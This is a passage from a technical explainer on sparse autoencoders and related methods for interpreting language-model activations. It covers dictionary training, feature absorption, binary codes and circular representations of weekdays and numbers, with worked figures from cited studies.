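With the pentagon of five features in two hidden units, the TopK rule can identify a single active feature, but it can pick the wrong one when two are active. Suppose the dictionary contains the five correct directions and *k* is 1. If only feature 1 is active, the sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The rule keeps the 1 and drops the overlaps, so the reconstruction is exact. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the largest sum is 0.62, for feature 2. The reconstruction is again exact, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The autoencoder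 has no error and uses only one entry, but that entry represents an inactive feature. Such coincidences should be much rarer with 768 dimensions, but the loss still rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries, whether or not those entries match the model's features.

Large dictionaries also tend to have many *dead* entries, which never activate. Up to 90 percent of entries were dead in some of Gao and colleagues' tests, and only 12 million of the 34 million entries in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were live. Gao and colleagues started the encoder with the same weights as the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million entries in their largest GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

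### Naming the entries

Training gives each entry a direction but no name, so researchers usually name it by showing a language model some passages that activate it and asking for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the entry, and the accuracy of these predictions is the entry's score. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) scored 1,000 entries per dictionary this way in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

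A description that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of an entry that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a description that covered every "stop". They therefore measured both *precision* (how often the entry is active when the description predicts it) and *recall* (how many of the entry's activations the description predicts). Their descriptions were simple word patterns, which they could test with little compute. One entry's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The second entry may still have a clear meaning that a word pattern can't express. But Gao and colleagues say that many activations picked at random, especially from GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning.

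### What the reader and the model gain and lose

One public autoencoder for GPT-2 small replaces the 768 activations for each token with about 65 active entries out of 25,000. A reader then has about 65 names to look up instead of 768 unnamed numbers. The entries also have more specific effects on the model's output. When Gao and colleagues removed single entries from GPT-2, the change was spread over the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible output tokens, compared with 60 percent when they removed single activations.

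But someone has to name 25,000 directions. The reconstruction also leaves out 7 percent of the variation in the activations, and nobody has named what that part contains.

Expanding the code does not improve the model, which still computes with its dense activations. Replacing those activations with the reconstruction makes the model worse. With the 16-million-entry reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

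### Counting the bits

The sparse code has many more units than the dense one, but it can still be the shorter description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, together with the decoder that reconstructs them. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data nearly all of the cost comes from the activations. For each active entry, the message has to say which of the *D* entries it is, which takes log₂ *D* bits, and how active it is, which takes *B* bits. The *description length* is therefore at most

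L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits per token. With 7 bits per value, GPT-2 small gives:

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One-hot | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The one-hot code has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so identifying one entry takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this code, but they get that figure by multiplying 1,999 by 7, whereas their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the one-hot code has a shorter one than the dense activations.

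The main problem with the one-hot code is the size of its dictionary. Suppose it only had to cover a billion tokens of text. Naming an entry would take 30 bits, but the friend would also need a billion directions at 5,376 bits each, so the dictionary alone would take as many bits as the dense activations. The sparse autoencoder's 25,000 directions add only 0.13 bits per token over the same text. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026) adds a training penalty for every dictionary entry that the data use at all. The paper tests this on images and video, not on the activations of text models.

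The comparison with dense activations is also slightly unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder loses 7 percent of the variation and the other codes lose none. Information theory gives an upper bound of ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per activation, for a dense code that may also lose 7 percent. That comes to 1,473 bits per token. The autoencoder's figure can also fall to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the 65 entries doesn't matter. Most of the saving in the table therefore comes from tolerating errors, not from sparsity.

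Ayonrinde and colleagues also looked for the shortest description of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. With a small dictionary and many active entries, the entries were dots and small fragments. With a large dictionary and few active entries, they looked like whole digits from the training set. The description was shortest in between, where the entries were pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes seem the most natural parts of a digit, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by looking at samples and didn't test how well people could use the entries.

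### Is the shortest description the most readable?

The dense code for the sixteen coloured shapes uses four bits, the minimum, but none of its units has a meaning.

Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring *independent additivity*, which means that a reader can understand each active entry separately and that the explanation of several entries is the sum of their separate explanations. They compare description lengths only among codes that meet this condition.

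Even then, the shortest code may not be the one a reader would choose. If each unit's state is sent separately, the sixteen units of the local code take 16 × 0.34 = 5.4 bits per item, and the eight units of the compositional code take 8 × 0.81 = 6.5 bits. The local code also requires sending only one activation per item instead of two. Its dictionary is twice as large, but the sender transmits it only once. The shortest description therefore has sixteen names such as "red circle" instead of eight reusable ones.

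Description length does better when features can be absent. Suppose two features are each present 10 percent of the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder could have one entry for each, or it could add an entry for the two together and use the other two only when one feature appears alone:

| Features appear together | Entries | L0 | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the time (chance) | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
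| 1% of the time (chance) | Three | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of the time | Two | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of the time | Three | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The third entry is better on sparsity in both cases, but it is better on description length only if the features appear together often enough, which is also when a reader might want a name for the combination. Description length is a weak guide in the first case because the difference is only about 0.02 bits.

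### "Red triangle" as one entry

Most autoencoders are trained for sparsity rather than description length, which favors entries for combinations of features. A red triangle takes one activation if it has its own entry, but two if "red" and "triangle" are separate entries. A penalty on total activation has a similar effect. If the two feature directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, separate entries have a total activation of 2, while a single entry that points halfway between them needs only √2, or about 1.41.

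Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with inputs that each had one of two colours and one of two shapes. They trained the copying network from *Toy Models of Superposition* to store the four features in two hidden units, then trained sparse autoencoders on those units. When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned combinations of the two. Only one of the five autoencoders shown learned any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, almost all the autoencoders learned the four combinations, and did so more cleanly.

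Readers of the post objected that the autoencoder receives only the hidden activations, which contain no record of the features the experimenters intended. In the version with equal strengths, all the activations lie exactly on the diagonals between colour and shape, so the combinations are arguably the true features of the data. Anders largely agreed.

The objection applies less to a third version, in which three-quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The autoencoders found the original features more often in this version, but still not reliably. A penalty on similar directions, tested on the earlier data, didn't help. These experiments used only two hidden units, so they provide little evidence about how often combinations replace simpler features in a language model.

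Bussmann and colleagues argue that the problem grows with the dictionary, since a larger one has room for more combinations.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide general features into specific ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A small dictionary might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Bussmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025) in which doubling the size of a dictionary produced one where only a third of the entries were new. The rest were versions of concepts that the smaller dictionary already had. The entries therefore depend partly on the size the researcher picks, and there is no more reason to treat one list as the model's own than the other.

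Splitting isn't always harmful. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines entries that detect a word's first letter and reports one for capital L and another for lowercase l. Both are easy to recognize, and a reader who wants any word starting with L can use the two together.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. The general entry remains but stops responding in certain cases, and more specific entries respond instead. Suppose one feature is present in 25 percent of inputs and a second in 5 percent, and the second never appears without the first. With a separate entry for each feature, the L0 is 0.30. The autoencoder can reduce this to 0.25 by adding the first feature's direction to the second entry and turning the first entry off whenever the second is on. The reconstruction remains perfect. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the loss, and a small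 autoencoder trained on such data learned exactly this solution. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive for "short", and an entry specific to that word was active instead. The second entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for S as the first entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Removing the second entry strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When they first took the probe's direction out of that entry, removing the rest had no significant effect.

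Looking only at the words that activate the S entry would not reveal the words it misses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. They warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on an entry to catch every case of something, such as deceptive behaviour.

Bussmann and colleagues reduced both problems with a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after nested Russian dolls. Its 65,536 entries form five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has 2,048 entries. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and the loss adds up all five errors. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, turning off the S entry for "short" increases the smallest dictionary's error. With 40 active entries per token on average, they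 compared it with *BatchTopK*, a variant of TopK in which the number of active entries can vary between tokens:

| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate is roughly the share of words for which the probe finds the right first letter but a more specific entry is active instead of the letter's own entries. Training took about 50 percent longer, and the names given to entries were about as accurate as before. Losing two points of reconstruction seems worthwhile for entries that behave as their names suggest. Reconstruction error is a poor way to choose between autoencoders because splitting and absorption lower it.

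Nesting is only a partial fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at a different sparsity level. The tests are also narrow. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges entries in a hierarchy, still measures splitting and absorption with the first-letter task, and it's unclear how well results about spelling apply to more abstract features.

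Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest handling hierarchies another way, by sending a specific entry only when its general one is active. If 10 percent of inputs involve an animal and half of those are birds, separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits, while "animal" followed by "bird or not" takes 0.569. The hierarchy therefore has a slightly shorter description length, but the separate entries are clearly sparser, with an L0 of 0.10 instead of 0.15.

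### Entries that are active on many tokens

Despite the sparsity rule, some entries in trained autoencoders are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Their activations are hard to interpret, so these dense entries could be artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by removing the directions of all such entries from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense entries. Removing the directions of the same number of sparse entries didn't have this effect. The dense entries therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

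Many of these entries come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An entry's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two entries to represent a property that can vary in two opposite directions. Most entries that were active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a near-exact opposite.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. That distance is relevant to every token, so there is no reason for a model to represent it sparsely. Others raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that start with the same letter. One of these was active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most started with R.

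Another kind of pair seems to change meaning between texts. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of such pairs and asked a language model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when given examples from other texts. Such a pair may represent an abstract property that nobody has recognized, but if its meaning depends on the text, no fixed name will fit it.

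A single direction can also be too limited because some features need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Researchers who already know what they are looking for and have labels can use a linear probe instead. Chanin and colleagues compared probes for the 26 possible first letters of a word with the autoencoder entries that matched them best. They used public dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. None of the dictionaries matched the probes' average score, which combines precision and recall. Entries in sparser dictionaries tended to be right most of the time when active but miss many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries caught more words but gave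 more false alarms.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the labels and the autoencoders were not. Gao and colleagues compared dictionary entries with the model's own activations, neither of which had been trained for the task. For each of 61 yes/no tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they found the single dictionary entry that best predicted the answer, and did the same with the model's activations. The dictionary entries did substantially better. So an autoencoder gives a reader better units than the model's neurons do, and it can suggest features that nobody thought to label. The evidence here favours a probe for reliably detecting a known property, though the probe's success wouldn't show that the model has a separate feature for that property.

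### Which readouts survive the compression

A probe can also work on the autoencoder's reconstruction, if the reconstruction preserves the information the probe is meant to detect. Suppose one autoencoder loses some of a model's information about grammar and another loses an equal amount of the model's information about sentiment. The two can have the same reconstruction error and the same L0, but a probe for sentiment will work better on the first autoencoder's reconstruction.

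Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that equal error and sparsity do not determine this choice, and adds a loss term to preserve linear readouts. During training, the method fits readouts to predict random targets, first from the original activations and then from the reconstruction, and penalizes differences between their predictions. On one layer of GPT-2 small, using a code with 16,384 entries and about 32 active per token, this reduced the differences by 10.6 to 11.4 percent in three pairs of runs. The reconstruction error stayed the same or fell very slightly.

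Between 67 and 69 percent of random targets clearly improved, and about 9 or 10 percent clearly got worse. These targets are random patterns over small groups of tokens, so the figures don't show which meaningful properties benefited.

Preserving more readouts also did not make the individual entries more readable. Deshpande tested this on another model, Pythia-160M, using probes limited to five entries on 60 families of concepts. The probes did very slightly worse with the new method than with ordinary training. The test compared only one pair of autoencoders, so the difference may not hold in general, but the result gives no evidence that concepts became concentrated in fewer entries.

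The model itself also uses the activations, and its weights can't adjust to the reconstruction. When Deshpande put the GPT-2 reconstructions back into the model, the new method kept predictions on ordinary text slightly closer to the original than an ordinary autoencoder did. But on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new method.

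## Forcing recovered features to be on or off

A sparse autoencoder's code records which entries are active and how strongly. An entry's name often fits only its strong activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model. One entry responds to documentation text in Python programs across the top 70% of its activation range. In the bottom 30%, it also responds to various text unrelated to code.

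The strengths of the active entries can carry a lot of information. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-2 small, the strengths take up 65 × 7 = 455 of the 1,405 bits per token. Someone who reads only the names of the active entries misses all of this information, much as a doctor misses what leaks through soft concept scores. One remedy is to allow only strengths of 0 and 1, so that the list of active entries is the whole code.

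### Rounding after training

The simplest way to get binary features is to round the activations of an ordinary autoencoder to 0 or 1. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, did this with public autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. For each text, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens, then set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained linear classifiers on these bits to detect toxic text, harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

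The bits worked better than word counts and better than probes on the model's own activations. But the probes used only the last token, while the bits summarized the whole text, so the autoencoder may not account for all of the improvement over the probes. Keeping the strengths of the top entries on each token sometimes worked slightly better but took more computation. These tasks therefore seem to depend little on exact strengths. The bits are not necessarily easier to read, because a total above 1 can come from one strong activation or from many weak ones that don't fit the entry's name.

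*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) rounds activations before matching entries to human labels. An entry whose strength encodes several concepts scores lower for not separating them. This is reasonable for yes/no concepts, but the paper's labels cover only those, so they can't show whether an entry's strength represents something graded, such as size.

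Rounding also hides near misses, because an entry that falls just short of its threshold gets the same 0 as one that doesn't fit at all. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined entries that were active for one input but not for another input with a consistent meaning. In most of the Gemma autoencoders, and in those for Llama 3.1 8B, many of these entries had weighted sums close to zero at the relevant noun, and few had clearly negative sums.

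### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had already built on/off codes into language models. A *codebook* is a dictionary of directions called codes. At each chosen place in the network, the method replaces the activations with the sum of the *k* codes closest to them in direction, each added at full length. Tamkin and colleagues trained the whole network under this restriction. They wanted discrete codes partly because earlier researchers had speculated that weak activations can carry information that someone reading only the strong ones would miss.

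The first test of the method used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which leads to ten others. The network reads the state numbers one digit at a time. Each of its feedforward layers has only 128 neurons to represent 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. With one active code per codebook, many codes stood for single states. Used as detectors, these codes were right 97.1 percent of the time when active, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neurons, whose thresholds were set to catch the same share of cases. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another made the network predict the second state's successors.

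However, only 64 percent of the transitions this network generated were valid, compared with 97 percent for the original. Allowing 128 active codes per codebook raised the valid share to 96 percent, but a reader would then have to look up 128 codes per codebook instead of one.

Tamkin and colleagues also converted a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight active codes per attention head. The converted model predicted 46.7 percent of tokens correctly, against 50.5 percent for the original, about the same as a model with 160 million parameters. Choosing eight codes out of 10,000 conveys log₂ C(10,000, 8), or 91 bits, so the 16 heads in a layer pass on 1,456 bits, less than a tenth of the 16,384 bits in ordinary 16-bit activations. When they froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy dropped to 31 percent. The model had to change substantially to work with on/off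 codes, so the codes describe the changed model better than the original.

### Binary coders for an unchanged model

Quirke and colleagues left the language model unchanged and added a binary step to the TopK design. Most of their experiments use *skip-transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from the block's input. The "skip" is a separate linear connection that makes part of the prediction without using the dictionary. The binary version computes

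*ŷ* = *W*_dec Binarise[TopK(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)] + *W*_skip *x* + *b*_dec

After the TopK step, Binarise replaces each remaining positive sum with 1. Every active entry then contributes its full direction, whether its sum was 0.1 or 10.

To train the encoder despite this rounding, Quirke and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, like the one that trained the 20-bit ImageNet codewords. Theirs calculates the adjustments as if the step from 0 to 1 were a smooth curve, the *sigmoid*

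σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*)

The slope of this curve is σ(*s*)(1 − σ(*s*)), which is 0.25 at *s* = 0 but only 0.018 at *s* = 4. Training therefore mostly adjusts entries that are close to switching on or off. Quirke and colleagues also used a sigmoid temperature of 2, which made training more stable.

The language model Llama 3.1 described 100 entries in each of four layers, using examples from across the range of activation strengths. It then used each description to separate 50 passages that activated the entry from 50 random ones that didn't. The entry's score combines the precision and recall of this sorting.

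On SmolLM2-135M, the binary entries scored at least as well as the continuous ones in every layer and at every value of *k*. But putting the binary coder into the language model damaged the model's predictions more than the continuous coder did. The binary entries also lost their advantage when Quirke and colleagues weighted each entry's score by how often the entry was active.

The weighting can change the average score a lot. Suppose 99 entries are each active on 0.1 percent of tokens and score 0.9, while another is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57. The weighted average is closer to what someone sees when they look up the active entries on a typical token.

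In layer 9, the most frequent binary entry was active on more than half of ten million tokens, while no continuous entry was active on more than 10 percent. The very frequent binary entries tended to have low scores, and the examples for one of them showed no recognizable pattern.

### Does polysemanticity move elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the coder moves information from weak activations into these frequent entries. If so, suppressing polysemanticity in one place makes it reappear in another, and it may be impossible to eliminate. They suspect this but cannot prove it.

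There is some evidence that unreadable entries matter to the model. Researchers sorted a binary transcoder's entries by readability score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. Removing each group had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions, except for two very readable groups, whose removal had a larger effect. So most of the low-scoring entries were about as useful per activation as entries with fairly high scores. But nobody has shown that a particular piece of information moved from weak activations into a frequent entry.

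The explanation doesn't fit the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, as well. The binary coder scored higher on this model even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. These results come from a single training run, so they may not be typical. Quirke and colleagues still don't recommend binary coders for most purposes.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, offer a theoretical reason why polysemanticity is hard to remove. In their toy model, each feature is present or absent and the directions are at right angles. If every dictionary entry represents one feature, then

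L0 + reconstruction error = average number of features present

Suppose two features always appear together, on 10 percent of tokens, so the right-hand side is 0.2. Giving each its own entry reconstructs them perfectly with an L0 of 0.2. Leaving one out lowers the L0 to 0.1 but adds an error of 0.1. A single entry that mixes the two has an L0 of 0.1 and no error, so training for sparsity and accuracy favours it.

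This supports the idea that readable entries have a disadvantage, but its size depends on which features occur together and can be zero. The model's features also have no strengths, so the theory doesn't predict that removing strengths will produce frequent, unreadable entries.

The binary coders did better when Quirke and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect labelled concepts from a few entries. They repeated this test after fine-tuning the coders to preserve the language model's predictions:

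| Layer of SmolLM2-135M | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' table, the binary coders are ahead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, although Quirke and colleagues write that these coders did worse before it. A code can have some unreadable entries and still have good entries for the concepts someone wants to detect.

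### Penalizing entropy across many tokens

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims that its binary features avoid the problem of frequent entries. Its autoencoder sets each entry to 1 if the entry's weighted sum is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise. Any number of entries can be on for one token, but two penalties, calculated over batches of 512 activation vectors, keep the code sparse.

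The first penalty is on entropy, which for a single entry is the information that an on/off unit conveys. (Cho and colleagues print only the first of the formula's two terms, but their test results fit the full formula.) An entry that is on half the time adds 1 bit to the total, and one that is on 1 percent of the time adds 0.08 bits. The second penalty, on covariance, discourages entries from switching on and off together. Without it, two copies of the same entry would count twice in the total entropy. The covariance penalty compares only two entries at a time, so it can miss an entry that is the exclusive-or of two others. The total entropy is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the code.

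They tested the method on artificial data with known entropy. Each example was the sum of a random subset of *r* perpendicular directions, each included half the time, so the entropy was *r* bits. The autoencoder's estimate closely matched *r* for values up to 512, but it was clearly too high without the penalties. These data suit a binary code perfectly because their features are already on or off.

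Cho and colleagues then used the method on two Llama 3.2 models, with four entries for each activation in the original layer. To name an entry, the language model GPT-4.1 looked for what five activating tokens had in common. It then judged whether up to eight other activating tokens fitted the name. The score is the share that did, and any entry with a score above zero counts as interpretable. The strongest general rival was a top-k autoencoder:

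| Llama 3.2 layer | Interpretable entries, top-k | Interpretable entries, binary | Mean score, top-k | Mean score, binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,763 | 2,449 | 0.445 | 0.439 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 2,542 | 3,624 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 2,684 | 4,140 | 0.452 | 0.382 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 2,004 | 3,971 | 0.418 | 0.323 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 2,508 | 6,805 | 0.425 | 0.348 |

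The binary autoencoder had the largest number of interpretable entries in four of the five layers, but a lower mean score than the top-k autoencoder in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to describe. Keeping only the best 3,500 of the 5,464 active binary entries in layer 11 raised the mean to 0.574, higher than that of any other method compared.

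But they did not trim the competing methods' entries. Dropping only the zero-scoring entries of the top-k autoencoder would raise its mean to 0.575. The fairer conclusion is that the binary autoencoder had about 800 more entries of similar average quality.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps the code sparse | At most *k* entries on per token | Entropy and covariance penalties over a batch |
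| Entries per original activation | 64 in the larger model | 4 |
| When an entry counts as active | Its bit is 1 | It is among the 10 most unusual bits for the token |
| Passages or tokens tested | 50 active, 50 inactive | Up to 8, all active |
| Weighting by frequency | Yes, as a second score | No |

The penalties explain part of the disagreement. TopK limits how many entries can be on for one token, but the same entry can be on for every token. The entropy penalty is computed across tokens and is highest for an entry that is on half the time. It is the same for an entry that is on 99 percent of the time as for one that is on 1 percent of the time.

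Cho and colleagues also count activations in a way that makes frequent entries harder to see. They measure how far an entry's bit is from its average value and call this *burstiness*. An entry that is usually on therefore counts as active when it turns off. If an entry is on half the time, its bit is always 0.5 away from its average, so other entries with rarer values can keep it out of the top ten on every token and make it look inactive.

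The difference in dictionary size doesn't explain why Cho and colleagues found fewer entries that are often on. Their dictionary is one-sixteenth the size, so with the same number of entries on per token, each would on average be on sixteen times as often. That alone would produce more such entries.

Their scoring test is also more lenient. It never checks tokens on which the entry is inactive, so a very broad name such as "common verbs" can get a perfect score. Quirke and colleagues do check inactive passages but choose them at random, which makes the test fairly easy. One of their binary entries got a perfect score for words about searching, although it was inactive for several uses of "search" in the same examples. Both studies rely on a language model's judgement. Mencattini and colleagues compared this kind of score with other measures of polysemanticity and found that it did worse than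 much simpler ones.

Quirke and colleagues provide better evidence about binarization, because their main comparison changes little else. Cho and colleagues changed the rounding, the penalties and the sparsity rule together, so their gains could come from the penalties. Training a TopK binary coder with the batch penalties would help separate these effects. Nobody appears to have published this comparison or an independent replication of either study.

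### Properties that come in degrees

Some of the information in activation strengths may be readable. For example, a feature for anger could be stronger in a furious letter than in a mildly annoyed one. A binary entry can only record whether its weighted sum passed a threshold, so representing eight levels of anger takes up to seven entries, such as "at least slightly angry" and "at least very angry". Each would probably score well, and together they would count as seven interpretable entries instead of one.

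Cho and colleagues agree that their method may divide continuous properties in this way. They also tested a version that combines several bits into one number before reconstruction, while keeping the number of directions the same. In layer 11 of the 1B model, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, this gave:

| Bits per direction | Reconstruction error | Interpretable entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
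| 1 | 0.0110 | 3,882 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 2,951 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 2,170 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,029 |

The top-k autoencoder had 2,540 interpretable entries by the same test, so the binary method no longer had more at three bits. We would expect this if many of the extra entries were different levels of the same property, but Cho and colleagues didn't check whether the entries that disappeared had similar names.

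The fall in error also shows that one bit per entry leaves out a lot. When Cho and colleagues rebuilt the activations of layer 5 from the bits, the average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.68. Even with ideal rescaling, a reconstruction with that similarity accounts for about 46 percent of a vector's squared length.

Quirke and colleagues propose a dictionary with both binary and continuous entries, where training determines how many of each to use. A reader could take the binary entries as yes/no answers, but would still have to find out what the strengths of the continuous ones mean.

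## How language models encode days, numbers and pairings

Sparse autoencoders, whether binary or continuous, assume that each feature has its own direction and that only its strength varies. This works for a feature such as "Python code", but the days of the week have an order that starts again after Sunday. A code that gives the seven days unrelated directions doesn't record that Monday is closer to Sunday than to Thursday.

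### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need two or more directions. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder would represent such a feature with many similar dictionary entries, because the sparsity rule discourages combining a few entries each time. So they grouped entries with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order, as did the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, another open language model.

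A two-dimensional pattern may be just two simpler features plotted together, such as latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how hard they were to split into simpler features, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. Such clear shapes may be rare. A comment on the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a search through about 2,000 Mistral 7B groups in which only the weekdays and months looked clearly interesting, though the commenter notes that the search method may be limited.

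A circular code represents each of the seven days with two numbers, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, the cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday, so the cosine alone can't distinguish the days in either pair. A linear readout of both numbers can select any single day. By Cover's formula, it can select 44 of the 128 possible groups of days, which are the runs of consecutive days plus the empty group and the full week. For example, it can select the weekend but not the group of Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

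To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

They then trained a probe that maps the activations at the day's name to a point on the circle. They moved this point to another day and replaced the rest of the activations with their average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle can also represent times between days. For example, Mistral placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

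These tests show that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they count forward by moving around it.

### Numbers as positions on several cycles

Two papers from 2024 proposed simple codes for numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* found a direction that tracks a number's size. Pushing the activations along it made the model give a larger answer in up to 73 percent of cases, but any larger number counted as a success. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* represented each digit of a number as one of ten positions on a circle. Its intervention moved a digit to the opposite side of the circle, which would turn a 2 into a 7. It also made the signal 19 times as strong, in case the model also represented the number in other ways.

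In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which read each number from 0 to 99 as a single token. They modelled the activations for a number as a weighted sum of the number itself, which gives a line, and its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

The position of 37 on a cycle is its remainder after division by the cycle's length. On the cycle of 5, the remainder is 2, which is two-fifths of a full turn, or 144 degrees:

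| Cycle length | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 (180°) | 1 (180°) | 0 (0°) |
| 5 | 2 (144°) | 0 (0°) | 2 (144°) |
| 10 | 7 (252°) | 5 (180°) | 2 (72°) |
| 100 | 37 (133.2°) | 25 (90°) | 62 (223.2°) |

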